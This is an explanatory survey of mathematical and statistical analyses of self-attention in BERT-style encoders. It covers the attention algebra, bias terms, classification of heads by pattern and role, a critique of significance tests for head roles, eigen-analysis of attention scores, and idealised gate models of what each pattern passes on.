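# Self-attention patterns in BERT-style encoders: what mathematical and statistical analyses have found

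## What does a BERT encoder compute, and what can be measured inside it?

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a neural network that turns a text into a set of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced it in *BERT* (2018). A transformer is a network built around attention, an operation that lets each position in a sequence draw on the vectors at other positions. An encoder is a transformer in which every token can attend to all the others, both before and after it. Text generators such as GPT use the same operation but let a token attend only to what precedes it.

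People use encoders to label, sort and search text, not to write it. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, still counts encoder-based classifiers among the main model families for fast decisions. Every attention operation in an encoder produces a square table of numbers, the attention matrix, which records how much each token draws on each other token. Mathematicians and statisticians have looked for structure in these matrices, in the trained weights that generate them and in the output vectors. Much of this work is meant to explain why an encoder assigns one label and not another.

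### From a sentence to a label

Devlin and colleagues released two sizes of BERT. The smaller, BERT-base, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. It represents each token with 768 numbers and has about 110 million trained parameters.

A tokeniser splits the sentence "The film was not good" into five pieces from a vocabulary of about 30,000, then puts a special token, [CLS], at the front and another, [SEP], at the end. For each of the seven tokens, the model looks up and adds three learned vectors, which represent the token, its position and the segment it belongs to (first or second text, in tasks that compare two). The seven sums, stacked as rows, form a 7 by 768 matrix X.

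BERT needs position vectors because attention ignores word order. Without them, shuffling the words would only shuffle the rows of the output. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used fixed sine and cosine waves as position vectors. *The Geometry of BERT* (Bonino, Ghione and Cirrincione, 2025) describes BERT with those waves too, but BERT learns its position vectors like any other parameter.

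X then passes through the 12 layers, which share a design but not their weights. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, write out the whole pass in twelve lines of pseudocode, leaving out only the segment vectors. Each layer begins with attention. A head holds three weight matrices of size 768 by 64 and three bias vectors of 64 numbers, and computes

Q = XW_Q + 1b_Qᵀ,  K = XW_K + 1b_Kᵀ,  V = XW_V + 1b_Vᵀ

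where 1 is a column of ones, so that every row receives the same bias. Row i of Q is the query vector of token i; the rows of K and V are the key and value vectors. The score of a pair (i, j) is the dot product of query i with key j, divided by √64 = 8. Vaswani and colleagues give the reason for the division: if the entries of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their dot product over 64 dimensions has variance 64. Scores that large, they suspected, push the next function into a region where its gradients almost vanish and training stalls.

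That function is the softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials in the same row. This gives the attention matrix A, here 7 by 7, with positive entries and rows that sum to 1. The head outputs AV, which gives each token a weighted average of the value vectors.

The twelve heads produce twelve 7 by 64 outputs. The layer joins these side by side into a 7 by 768 matrix and multiplies it by another learned matrix, the output projection, which mixes the heads' outputs. A residual connection adds the result to the original X. Layer normalisation then takes each token vector separately, subtracts the mean of its 768 entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Next, the feed-forward block expands each token vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a smooth nonlinear function called GELU, and shrinks the result back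 to 768. The layer ends with another residual sum and another normalisation.

Attention is the only step in the encoder where one token's vector can affect another's. In each BERT-base layer, the attention step has about 2.4 million parameters and the feed-forward block has about 4.7 million, so a study of attention alone leaves out about two thirds of the layer's parameters.

The weights come from two rounds of training. In the first, pre-training, Devlin and colleagues used about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the model to recover each one from the final vector at its position. They replaced 80% of these tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. They varied the input this way so that the model would not depend on the mask symbol, which does not appear in later use. At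 the same time, they trained the model to decide from the final [CLS] vector whether the second of two passages really followed the first.

The second round of training, fine-tuning, adapts the model to a labelled task. It adds a small classifier on top of the final [CLS] vector and adjusts all the parameters together over a few passes through the labelled data. In Devlin and colleagues' version, the classifier is a single matrix with one row per label, followed by a softmax. Bonino and colleagues, whose test case is classifying coronavirus variants by their RNA, put an extra layer of 768 units between the [CLS] vector and the output. In both versions the label depends on only one of the seven final vectors, so in the twelfth layer only the [CLS] row of each attention matrix can influence it. The other six rows contribute only to vectors that the classifier doesn't use. In earlier layers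 every row can matter, because information from any token can still reach [CLS] in a later layer.

### One head on three tokens

Consider a small example of the attention step in which token vectors have two entries and the head has one dimension, so queries, keys and values are single numbers and the divisor is 1. The token vectors are (1, 0) for "not", (0, 1) for "good" and (−1, 0) for [SEP]. The query weights are (0, 2), the key weights are (1, 0) and the value weights are (1, 3). The query bias is −1, and the key and value biases are zero.

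The queries for "not", "good" and [SEP] are −1, 1 and −1. The keys are 1, 0 and −1, and the values are 1, 3 and −1. The three scores for "good" are therefore 1, 0 and −1. Their exponentials are 2.718, 1 and 0.368, which sum to 4.086. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the middle row of the table.

| Token | weight on "not" | weight on "good" | weight on [SEP] | head output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
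| "not" | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.16 |
| "good" | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.31 |
| [SEP] | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.16 |

The head output for "good" is 0.665 × 1 + 0.245 × 3 − 0.090 × 1 = 1.31. "Good" attends mostly to "not", as one might want from a head that handles negation. "Not" attends mostly to [SEP] because of the bias rather than the meaning of the words.

### The four terms of the score

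Multiplying out the queries and keys with their biases gives

QKᵀ = XMXᵀ + 1b_QᵀW_KᵀXᵀ + XW_Qb_K1ᵀ + 1b_Qᵀb_K1ᵀ,  with M = W_QW_Kᵀ.

Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020) set out this expansion in *Multi-Head Attention*, and Bonino and colleagues repeat it for BERT. The first term depends on both tokens through the query-key matrix M. The term with b_Q and W_K depends only on the token attended to. The term with W_Q and b_K depends only on the attending token, so it is constant along a row. The product of the two biases is the same for every pair.

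Constants along a row have no effect. If c is added to every score s_j in a row, the softmax becomes

exp(s_j + c) / Σ_k exp(s_k + c) = exp(c) exp(s_j) / (exp(c) Σ_k exp(s_k)) = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k).

Both terms that contain the key bias therefore drop out. If the toy head has a key bias of 5, for example, its keys become 6, 5 and 4, and the scores for "good" change from 1, 0 and −1 to 6, 5 and 4. The gaps between the scores do not change, and neither does the attention matrix.

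The remaining terms are XMXᵀ and the one with b_Q and W_K. Cordonnier and colleagues call these "context" and "content", though the second is easier to remember as the key-only term. In the toy head, the key-only term adds −1, 0 and 1 to the three columns in every row. Without it, the rows for "not" and [SEP] spread their weight equally over the three tokens, while the row for "good" puts 0.867 of its weight on "not". The extra attention to [SEP] therefore came only from the key-only term.

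Softmax exponentiates each score, so an added term becomes a multiplier. The key-only term multiplies the whole [SEP] column by e ≈ 2.718 and divides the "not" column by the same number before each row is rescaled to sum to 1. In *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers*, Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione (2026) built this effect into image encoders by giving every token an extra score, computed from its own vector and shared by all queries. They showed that this score acts as a gate on the token's column: a large value promotes the token for every query, and a value of minus infinity removes it. After training, the extra score came close to the average query-key score of its column, more so in deeper layers. BERT's key-only term has the same form, but we can't tell from these image results how large it is in a trained BERT.

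Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, checked the algebra on versions of RoBERTa-large, a retrained relative of BERT, that others had fine-tuned for classification. They replaced one kind of bias at a time, in every attention module, with random numbers between −5 and 5. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the original accuracy was 0.964. Random key biases left it at 0.964, random query biases reduced it to 0.701, and random value biases reduced it to 0.491, which is about chance.

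The key-bias result is clear, but the query-bias result is harder to interpret because random values of that size are a drastic intervention and do not show how much the trained biases contribute. Setting the query biases to zero is a gentler test that removes the key-only term from the attention weights and changes nothing else in the layer. When Namazifar and colleagues did this to RoBERTa-base on 100 sentences from Wikipedia, the largest change in any entry of the final vectors was between 1 and 10. Zeroing the key biases changed entries by at most 0.0001, which is rounding error. The trained key-only term therefore affects the final vectors, but they did not measure how removing it affects accuracy.

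The value bias b_V adds the same vector to every token's head output, regardless of the attention pattern. Each row of A sums to 1, so the attention-weighted average of b_V is b_V.

### Weights, attention matrices and token vectors

Studies of BERT measure three kinds of object, and a finding about one does not automatically hold for the others.

After training, the weights are the same for every text. M is the natural object to study for attention scores, and its rank and singular values describe it. The rank is the number of linearly independent rows. The singular values are the factors by which M stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions, and the rank equals the number of nonzero singular values. In BERT-base, M is 768 by 768, but it is the product of a 768-by-64 matrix and a 64-by-768 matrix, so its rank is at most 64. In the toy head, M has rows (0, 0) and (2, 0), so its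 rank is 1 and its only nonzero singular value is 2. The score is 2 for "good" attending to "not" and 0 for the reverse. The two directions can have different scores under M, which is one reason Bonino and colleagues decline to call it an inner product.

It makes sense to study the product W_QW_Kᵀ rather than W_Q and W_K themselves because the separate matrices are partly arbitrary. For example, doubling the query weights and bias while halving the key weights and bias leaves every score unchanged. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) shows more generally that, for any invertible 64 by 64 matrix S, one can replace W_Q by W_QS and W_K by W_K(S⁻¹)ᵀ, adjust the biases to match, and obtain the same attention. That leaves 64² = 4,096 undetermined degrees of freedom among the 98,304 query and key weights of a head, or 1 in 24.

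This limits what we can conclude from some published measurements. Bonino and colleagues report, for one head in layer 1, a largest singular value of 1.72 for W_Q and 2.68 for W_K, and take such stretching as a sign of which directions the head selects. Rescaling would turn both numbers into about 2.15 without changing any attention weights. The difference between them may reflect how training went, but it has no bearing on what the head computes. Cordonnier and colleagues avoid the problem by working with the product, M. In BERT-base, they found that the M of a single head makes fairly full use of its 64 dimensions. When they combined the twelve heads of a layer, about a third of the 768 dimensions captured nearly all of the variance, so the heads rely on many of the same directions.

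Attention matrices depend on the text as well as the model's weights. BERT-base produces 144 of them for every input. For a text of 512 tokens, its maximum, that comes to almost 38 million attention weights, so analysts rely on summaries. A common one is the entropy of a row, −Σ p log p over its weights p. It is zero when all the weight is on one token and log n when the weight is spread evenly over n tokens. Each row of the toy matrix has an entropy of 0.83, against a maximum of log 3 ≈ 1.10, even though the rows favour different tokens. Entropy measures how concentrated attention is, but not which tokens receive it. It also depends on the scale of the scores. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) proves that multiplying the scores by a positive factor makes attention sharper or flatter, even though their order stays the same. Attention matrices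 also leave out the value vectors, and a weight of 0.665 on a token whose value vector is close to zero passes on almost nothing.

The token vectors are the rows of X between layers. Researchers usually compare two of them by cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In the toy example, "not" and [SEP] start as exact opposites, but their attention rows are identical, so the head produces the same output for both. Repeated averaging of this kind could in principle make all token vectors converge, an effect known as rank collapse. The residual connection works against this by adding the original vectors back.

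### Where newer encoders differ

Most of the analysis concerns BERT and its close relatives, but newer encoders are designed differently. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT, which keeps the [CLS] and [SEP] tokens and the width of 768 but changes much of the rest of the design.

| | BERT-base | ModernBERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 22 |
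| Parameters | 110 million | 149 million |
| Longest input | 512 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Word order | learned position vectors added to the input | rotary positions |
| Reach of attention | whole text in every layer | whole text in every third layer, a 128-token window in the rest |
| Query and key biases | yes | no |
| Layer normalisation | after each residual sum | before each attention or feed-forward step |
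| Tokens hidden in training | 15% | 30% |
| Next-sentence task | yes | no |

Several of these changes affect the algebra above. Rotary position embeddings rotate each query and key by angles proportional to its position in the text, so the score depends on the distance between the two tokens. Each head therefore has a different query-key matrix, W_QRW_Kᵀ, for each distance, where R is the rotation for that distance. Analyzing W_QW_Kᵀ alone covers only distance zero. The rotations also make W_Q and W_K individually less arbitrary, since most choices of S no longer cancel. Morrow estimates that the number of undetermined degrees of freedom per head falls from the square of the head's dimension to roughly the dimension itself, from 4,096 to 64.

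ModernBERT has no biases in its queries and keys, so it has no explicit key-only term, but it can still favour certain tokens whatever the query. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* also covers this case for vectors without normalisation, where a constant component shared by all token vectors can restore whatever the biases contribute. If every x_i contains the same vector u, then x_iMx_jᵀ contains uMx_jᵀ, which is the same for every i and so acts as a key-only term. Whether ModernBERT does this has to be measured.

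The local window makes no difference to a short sentence. In a long document, though, a token far from the start cannot attend to [CLS] in about two thirds of the layers, so the attention matrices in those layers cannot have a full-length column of high weights. Without the next-sentence task, pre-training does not use the final [CLS] vector; only fine-tuning does. Moving the normalisation also lets the running sum of vectors grow in length from one layer to the next, which affects any measure based on vector length.

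Warner and colleagues compared their encoder, which mixes layers of local and whole-text attention, with a version that used whole-text attention in every layer. The two performed identically on downstream tasks, even after training on 100 billion tokens. Two encoders can apparently do equally well on such tasks even when most of their layers produce attention matrices of quite different shape.

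## What patterns do the attention matrices show, and how can heads be sorted by them?

Researchers usually draw an attention matrix as a grid, with darker cells for larger weights. In BERT, the same few patterns recur: dark vertical stripes, diagonals and squares. Researchers began counting these patterns in 2019, and much of the later work either reuses those early categories or tries to give them a firmer statistical basis.

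### Five types of map

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, sorted attention maps into five types. In a vertical map, nearly every token attends to the same few positions, which appear as dark columns. In a diagonal map, each token attends to the one before or after it. A third type combines these two patterns. In a block map, the input has two sentences and each token attends to tokens in its own sentence. Maps that fit none of these four types are classed as heterogeneous.

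To count the types, they ran random examples through copies of BERT-base fine-tuned on tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, and labelled about 400 maps by hand. They then trained an image classifier, an eight-layer convolutional network, on the labels. It reached an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.86 on the labelled maps. They used it to sort the maps from up to 1,000 validation examples per task.

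Kovaleva and colleagues expected to find grammar and meaning mainly in the heterogeneous maps, which made up 32% of all maps on MRPC, a set of possible paraphrases, and 61% on QQP, a set of question pairs from Quora. They treat these figures as upper bounds on the share of maps that encode grammar or meaning, because a map without an obvious shape need not reflect anything linguistic. But the bounds apply only to structure beyond adjacency. A verb often stands next to its subject, so a diagonal map can also link grammatically related words.

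The vertical stripes fell almost entirely on [CLS] in the earlier layers and [SEP] in the later ones, although the researchers had also expected some on nouns, verbs or negation words. After fine-tuning on QNLI, the task of classifying whether a sentence answers a question, some heads attended more to negation words, but the weights were negligible compared with those on the special tokens.

How a head is classified depends on which quantity its map shows. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) applied the same five classes to attention weights multiplied by the norms of the vectors they weight. This reduced the apparent attention to special tokens, so the share of diagonal maps rose and the share of vertical-plus-diagonal maps fell. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) clustered the heads of BERT-large by the distances they attend over, without hand labels, and found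 similar types: diagonal, vertical, dense, and a mixture of dense and vertical.

### Neighbours and grammar

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, measured the attention weights of pre-trained BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens each. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, put more than half of their attention on the previous token on average. Five heads, in layers 1, 2, 3 and 6, put more than half on the next token. Some heads in the lower layers spread their attention so widely that no word typically received more than 10%, which makes their output close to an average over the whole text. The [CLS] row of the last layer was also broad, with an average entropy of 3.89, the same as an even spread over about 49 tokens.

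For grammar, Clark and colleagues used newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, whose annotations link each word to the word it depends on, here called its parent. For example, a determiner such as "the" depends on its noun, and a direct object depends on its verb. BERT's tokeniser splits about 8% of the words in this corpus into pieces, so the team added up the attention weights going to a word's pieces and averaged the weights coming from them. They then used each head as a parser without further training, taking the other word that receives the most attention as the prediction for each word and leaving out [CLS] and [SEP]. They tried both directions, from dependent to parent and from parent to dependent. The baseline always picks the word at a fixed distance, using the best distance for each relation.

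The table gives some of the results. Head 8-11 is head 11 in layer 8, and an offset of −2 means two words to the left.

| Relation | Best head | Accuracy (%) | Fixed-offset baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 (+1) |
| Direct object and verb | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 (−2) |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 (+1) |
| Possessive and noun | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 (+1) |
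| Object and preposition | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 (−2) |
| Noun modifier and noun | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 (+1) |
| Subject and verb | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 (+1) |
| All relations | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 (+1) |

The results for determiners and direct objects are hard to explain by distance alone, but distance could easily account for the result for noun modifiers. The best of 144 heads, each tried in two directions, beats the fixed-distance rule there by only 0.2 points, so the margin is not evidence that the head tracks anything more than distance. No single head parses whole sentences well.

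Head 5-4 also links mentions of the same person or thing. It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for a rule that looks for a matching main word and 69% for a more elaborate set of rules. Clark and colleagues also trained a small probe on fixed word vectors and the attention weights of all 144 heads, and it found the right parent for 77% of words. The word vectors contributed to that figure, but the probe clearly outperformed a network given only word vectors and distances between words.

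Kovaleva and colleagues tried to rule out adjacency as an explanation by keeping only related words at least two tokens apart. They used 473 short sentences from FrameNet, a database that marks which words fill which roles in a described situation. In two of the 144 heads, the highest weight on a related pair averaged 0.201 and 0.209, above the 99th percentile for all heads. One such pair is "he" and "agitated" in "He was becoming agitated". When they searched without the distance restriction for heads that link verbs to subjects or nouns to pronouns, the candidates were heads with diagonal maps.

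They suspected that English word order was responsible, and suggested studying languages that put the verb last or order words freely. Researchers still study such languages far less than English. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies of syntax in transformers and found that 69% covered only English. BERT alone accounted for 30% of the results.

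### Testing a head's role across many texts

Most of these figures are averages, and a head can behave differently from one text to the next. In head 8-10, direct objects attend to their verbs, but words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP], so the head's average attention to verbs depends on how many direct objects the texts contain. Attention also varies with the kind of text. Khovansky and Mukhanov (2026), in *Quantifying Meaning with SCAPE-T*, combined three statistics of BERT's attention into one score: attention from tokens to themselves, attention to [CLS], and similarity between heads. Given a sentence from a technical Wikipedia article and one from a children's story, the score ranked the technical sentence as more complex 78.5% of the time, even with word lengths matched.

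In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) proposed one score and one statistical test for all roles. They pre-trained their own BERT-base, fine-tuned it separately on four GLUE tasks, and ran 1,000 test inputs per task through it.

One way to sort heads starts by listing the tokens that a head with a given role should attend to, called the attention sieve. For a local head, the sieve contains the current token and the two tokens on either side; for a delimiter head, [CLS] and [SEP]; and for a block head, the tokens in the same sentence. For a syntactic head, it contains the tokens that an automatic parser links to the current one, for example as subject or direct object.

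The sieve bias score is the average weight on a token in the sieve, divided by the average weight on any token in the text. Since a row of attention weights sums to 1, the average weight in a text of n tokens is 1/n, and the score simplifies to

β = nw / s

where w is the total weight on the sieve and s is the number of tokens in it. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1. In the three-token example above, "good" put 0.665 of its attention on "not". If the sieve contains only "not", the score is 3 × 0.665 / 1 ≈ 2.0.

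Each input gives one score per head and role, so every head has 1,000 scores for each role and task. The null hypothesis is that the head's mean score over all possible inputs is no higher than a threshold, which Pande and colleagues set at 3. The test statistic is

z = (m − 3) / (d / √1000)

where m is the mean of the 1,000 scores and d is their standard deviation. They use a one-tailed test, because only a score above the threshold counts in favour of the role. If the p-value is below 0.05, which requires z to exceed 1.645, they assign the role to the head. They test each role separately, so a head can end up with several roles or none.

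### Which roles the heads fill

On average across the four tasks, 73.43% of the 144 heads (about 106) qualified as delimiter heads, and only 9.37% (13 to 14) had no role. An average of 70.9% of the syntactic heads were also local, ranging from 42.1% to 88.8% by task. Across heads, the local and syntactic scores had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.85. Heads for subjects tended to attend to the next tokens, and heads for direct objects to the previous ones, as English word order would suggest. Block heads overlapped little with local or syntactic heads.

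Heads with several roles were most common in layers 5 to 9 for three of the tasks, but in earlier layers for QQP. One head in layer 7 of the QNLI model had eight of the nine roles in a finer classification. In the last three layers, delimiter heads were often the only ones with any role.

Fine-tuning changed the scores mainly in the last four of the twelve layers. In those layers, the average block score rose and the average delimiter score fell, mostly because attention to [SEP] decreased while attention to [CLS] stayed about the same. Kovaleva and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they compared attention maps before and after fine-tuning. The last two layers changed most on six of seven tasks.

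### How much weight the labels can bear

The share of attention a head needs to reach the threshold of 3 depends on the lengths of the text and the sieve. In a 50-token input with one [CLS] and two [SEP] tokens, an even spread would give these three tokens 6% of the attention, so a head reaches a score of 3 by giving them 18%. A local head needs 30%, and a syntactic head whose sieve contains a single word needs 6%. A "delimiter head" in this sense may therefore send most of its attention elsewhere, whereas the positional heads that Clark and colleagues counted put more than half of theirs on one neighbour.

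The same arithmetic helps explain why so many syntactic heads are also local. Suppose a head ignores grammar and spreads 40% of its attention evenly over the five tokens of the local sieve. Each token receives 8%, four times the even share of 2%, so a grammatically related word scores 4 inside the window and about 0.7 outside it. If three quarters of the related words fall inside, the mean score is about 3.2, and the head is classified as syntactic.

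Pande and colleagues chose a threshold of 3 because it was the smallest integer above the mean of all their scores, 2.8, and because it gave clear decisions, with only 1.8% of the p-values falling between 0.05 and 0.95. But the clear decisions come largely from the sample size. For example, with 1,000 inputs and a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 0.063, so any mean more than about 0.1 away from the threshold gives a p-value close to 0 or 1. Almost any threshold with few heads near it would also give clear decisions, so they don't show that heads divide naturally into two kinds. Pande and colleagues mention that 2 is also a reasonable choice but report results only for 3.

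The test also doesn't fully solve the problem of variation between texts. Pande and colleagues object that a few extreme inputs can inflate an average, and their test does reject some heads whose sample mean is only slightly above 3, but it is still a test of the mean. A head that scores 1 on 70% of inputs and 10 on the rest has a mean of 3.7 and a standard deviation of about 4.1. It passes easily, with a z of 5.4, although it shows no preference on most inputs. The proportion of inputs on which a head exceeds the threshold would be more informative.

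The block heads are also hard to reconcile with the threshold of 3. The total weight w cannot exceed 1, so a token in a sentence of s tokens can score at most n/s. The scores in each sentence therefore sum to at most n, and those in two sentences to at most 2n. Averaged over the n tokens, the score cannot be much higher than 2, so no head should pass the threshold. Yet Pande and colleagues found block heads in all three tasks with two-sentence inputs. The paper doesn't mention padding, the filler tokens that bring inputs to a common length, but perhaps they counted it as part of n. That would raise the limit, though it would also make it easier for heads to qualify for every other role.

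The paper runs 2,304 tests (144 heads × four roles × four tasks) and describes no correction for multiple testing. If every head were exactly at the threshold, about 115 tests would pass by chance. In practice, a correction would probably change little. The strictest common method, dividing 0.05 by 2,304, raises the required z from 1.645 to about 4.1. With a standard deviation of 2, the mean would then have to exceed 3.26 instead of 3.10. Moving the threshold from 3 to 2 or 4 would matter much more.

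More recent work on text generators controls more strictly for chance and for attention to adjacent words. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) looked for heads that attend to the word that settles an ambiguous word's meaning. Since that word often comes immediately before the ambiguous one, the study first subtracted each head's general attention to the previous token. It then ran a one-tailed paired test for every head at every training checkpoint, correcting for multiple tests. In the larger of two models, 11 heads passed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether heads keep such roles when the inputs change, and found that 77% to 87% did on new samples of text. Nobody seems to have repeated this check on the roles assigned to BERT heads.

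### Patterns that stay in the same position

In *Eigen Analysis of Self-Attention and its Reconstruction from Partial Computation*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) studied how many separate patterns are needed to describe all heads together, regardless of their roles. They used BERT-base's attention scores before the softmax, on inputs of 128 tokens. One head's scores for one text form a 128 by 128 matrix, which can be written as a single column a with 16,384 entries. They averaged aaᵀ over all texts, layers and heads, and computed the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the result.

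Each eigenvector is a 128 by 128 pattern, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the scores' total squared size, or energy, lies along that pattern. If every score matrix were a mixture of the same diagonal and the same vertical stripe, in varying amounts, only two eigenvalues would be above zero. In BERT-base, the largest 200 of the 16,384 eigenvalues accounted for more than 90% of the energy. This result describes the whole collection of score matrices and is separate from the limit of 64 on the rank of a single head's query-key matrix.

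The concentration developed during training, mostly in the first quarter. At the start, the top 100 eigenvalues accounted for only 35% of the energy. Later layers used fewer dimensions than earlier ones. The patterns also carried over to a larger model, with the top 250 eigenvectors of BERT-base capturing more than 70% of the energy in BERT-large. The leading patterns were mostly diagonals shifted to one side, similar to the diagonal maps that Kovaleva and colleagues had labelled by eye.

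Bhojanapalli and colleagues attribute this to the structure of language, but their method favours patterns tied to position because it compares the same cell, such as row 10 and column 9, across all texts. A head that always attends to the previous token fills the same cells in every text and produces a large eigenvalue, whereas a head that links objects to verbs fills different cells in each sentence, so its energy spreads over many eigenvectors. The researchers also did not subtract the average score matrix, so a pattern that never changes counts towards the energy too. They did test removing each row's mean, which does not affect the softmax output, and found similar results.

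A model trained on exact attention scores relies on the small remainder outside the leading eigenvectors. Keeping only the 16 leading eigenvectors for each row of a trained BERT-base lowered its accuracy at recovering masked words from 66.0% to 50.8%, and keeping 64 gave 61.0%. A model trained from the start to compute 32 of the 128 scores in each row and estimate the rest reached up to 65.6%, so a network can learn to work with approximate scores.

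Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025), in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, show that averages over positions can be misleading. When they summed a head's attention maps over many texts, they got a diagonal, sometimes shifted by one token. But in single maps from the last layer, most of the weight lies in columns at full stops and commas.

For example, suppose each token in a 128-token text gives 0.7 of its attention to a full stop, 0.05 to itself, and the rest to other tokens. In any one map, the full stop's column is 14 times as strong as the diagonal. If the full stop is equally likely to be anywhere else in the text, the average map has 0.05 on the diagonal and 0.95/127 ≈ 0.0075 in every other cell, so the diagonal is nearly seven times as strong as any other cell.

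### Similarity between head outputs

Halevi and colleagues therefore compared the outputs of each head. If H is the 128 by 64 matrix of a head's output vectors for one text, their context similarity matrix is HHᵀ, in which each entry is the dot product of two tokens' outputs. Unlike cosine similarity, a dot product grows with the length of the vectors. In the three-token example, the identical outputs of "not" and [SEP] have a product of 0.03, while "not" and "good" have a product of 0.21. A high value also does not mean that either token attends to the other, since attending to the same third token can make their outputs similar.

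They applied this to pre-trained BERT-base and recorded how far apart the most similar tokens were over 20,000 texts. In layer 1 (numbering starts at 0, so layer 11 is the last), similar pairs occurred at almost any distance. In layer 6, nearly all of them were very close together. In layer 11, similar pairs were somewhat farther apart and tended to lie within the same sentence.

The contrast between layers 1 and 6 is the clearest of these results. The evidence for layer 11 is weaker than it may look. Halevi and colleagues report a mean distance below 50 for every head but one, but two positions picked at random from 128 are on average 43 apart, so the preference for short distances shows in the shape of the histograms, not in the means. They also compare the share of pairs within a sentence with 33%, because a text of this length has three or four sentences. If one sentence is longer than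 the others, the share expected by chance can exceed 33%. For example, sentences of 64, 32 and 32 tokens give about 37%. A preference for nearby tokens would raise the share further, even if the head does not respond to sentence boundaries.

Head 8 is the exception in layer 11, giving similar outputs to repetitions of the same word anywhere in the text. In a passage about policing at British airports, it paired "airport" near the beginning with "airport" more than 100 tokens later. For each of the other heads in the layer, the pairs tended to center on one token, which usually differed between heads in the same text.

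### Comparing encoders

*All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) compared 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. Their attention weights were similar and mostly remained so after fine-tuning, while the token vectors in the deeper layers varied more. This suggests that the attention patterns in one BERT model are largely shared by others trained the same way, which makes sorting a single model's heads more informative.

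In *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) averaged each encoder's attention over all heads and layers to get one map per text, then used a standard measure of image similarity to match maps between encoders. Between BERT-base and ELECTRA-base, an encoder trained to spot replaced words, the most similar map came from the same text about 92% of the time. For pairs that included RoBERTa-base, the figure ranged from 51.9% to 75.9%, perhaps because RoBERTa splits words into different pieces. The similarity disappeared when they disturbed the trained weights. Some of the matches may rest on simple clues such as the positions of full stops, which could leave similar stripes in any encoder. But the maps also contain information about grammar, since a parser trained only on BERT-base's averaged maps found the right parent for 81% of words.

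Heads that match repeated words also appear in several models. Kovaleva and colleagues found two, in the second and fourth layers, that gave high weights to words appearing in both sentences of a pair. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, studied three encoders that process a search query and a document together and score how well the two match. Heads in the early and middle layers linked occurrences of the same token in the query and the document, while heads in the last layers linked tokens with similar meanings in context. For most of these heads, the attention query and key weights explain the behaviour, because they produce higher scores for links between the two texts than for links within one, and high scores for tokens with similar vectors.

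## What does each pattern let through, and why do so many heads attend to [SEP]?

An attention matrix A affects the rest of the network only through the head output AV, so two heads with the same A can produce very different outputs if their value vectors V differ. Bonino and colleagues work out AV for each of the common patterns, which they call gates, and name most of them after what they let through.

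### The gate model

Bonino and colleagues replace the real attention matrix with an idealised one in which the pattern entries are as large as possible and the weights are as even as possible. A row with k pattern entries has 1/k in each of them and 0 elsewhere, and a row with none has 1/n everywhere.

In this example, the four tokens [CLS], "not", "good" and [SEP] have value vectors (2, 0), (−4, 2), (6, 2) and (0, 0). Their mean is (1, 1). The table shows what each token receives from the head.

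| Pattern | Name | [CLS] | "not" | "good" | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical line on "not" | directional gate | (−4, 2) | (−4, 2) | (−4, 2) | (−4, 2) |
| Diagonal | open gate | (2, 0) | (−4, 2) | (6, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Diagonal, one place back | backward contextual gate | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (−4, 2) | (6, 2) |
| Diagonal, one place forward | forward contextual gate | (−4, 2) | (6, 2) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
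| Block on "not" and "good" | cluster head | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Single point, "good" to "not" | instance gate | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (−4, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Uniform | closed gate | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

A vertical line on token j is the matrix 1e_jᵀ, where e_j has a 1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. Its output, 1e_jᵀV = 1v_jᵀ, has the value vector of token j in every row. The uniform pattern is 11ᵀ/n, and its output has the mean value vector in every row. Both outputs have rank 1. The diagonal is the identity matrix, so its output is V. Bonino and colleagues also consider a horizontal line, but prefer to treat it as a few single points in the same row.

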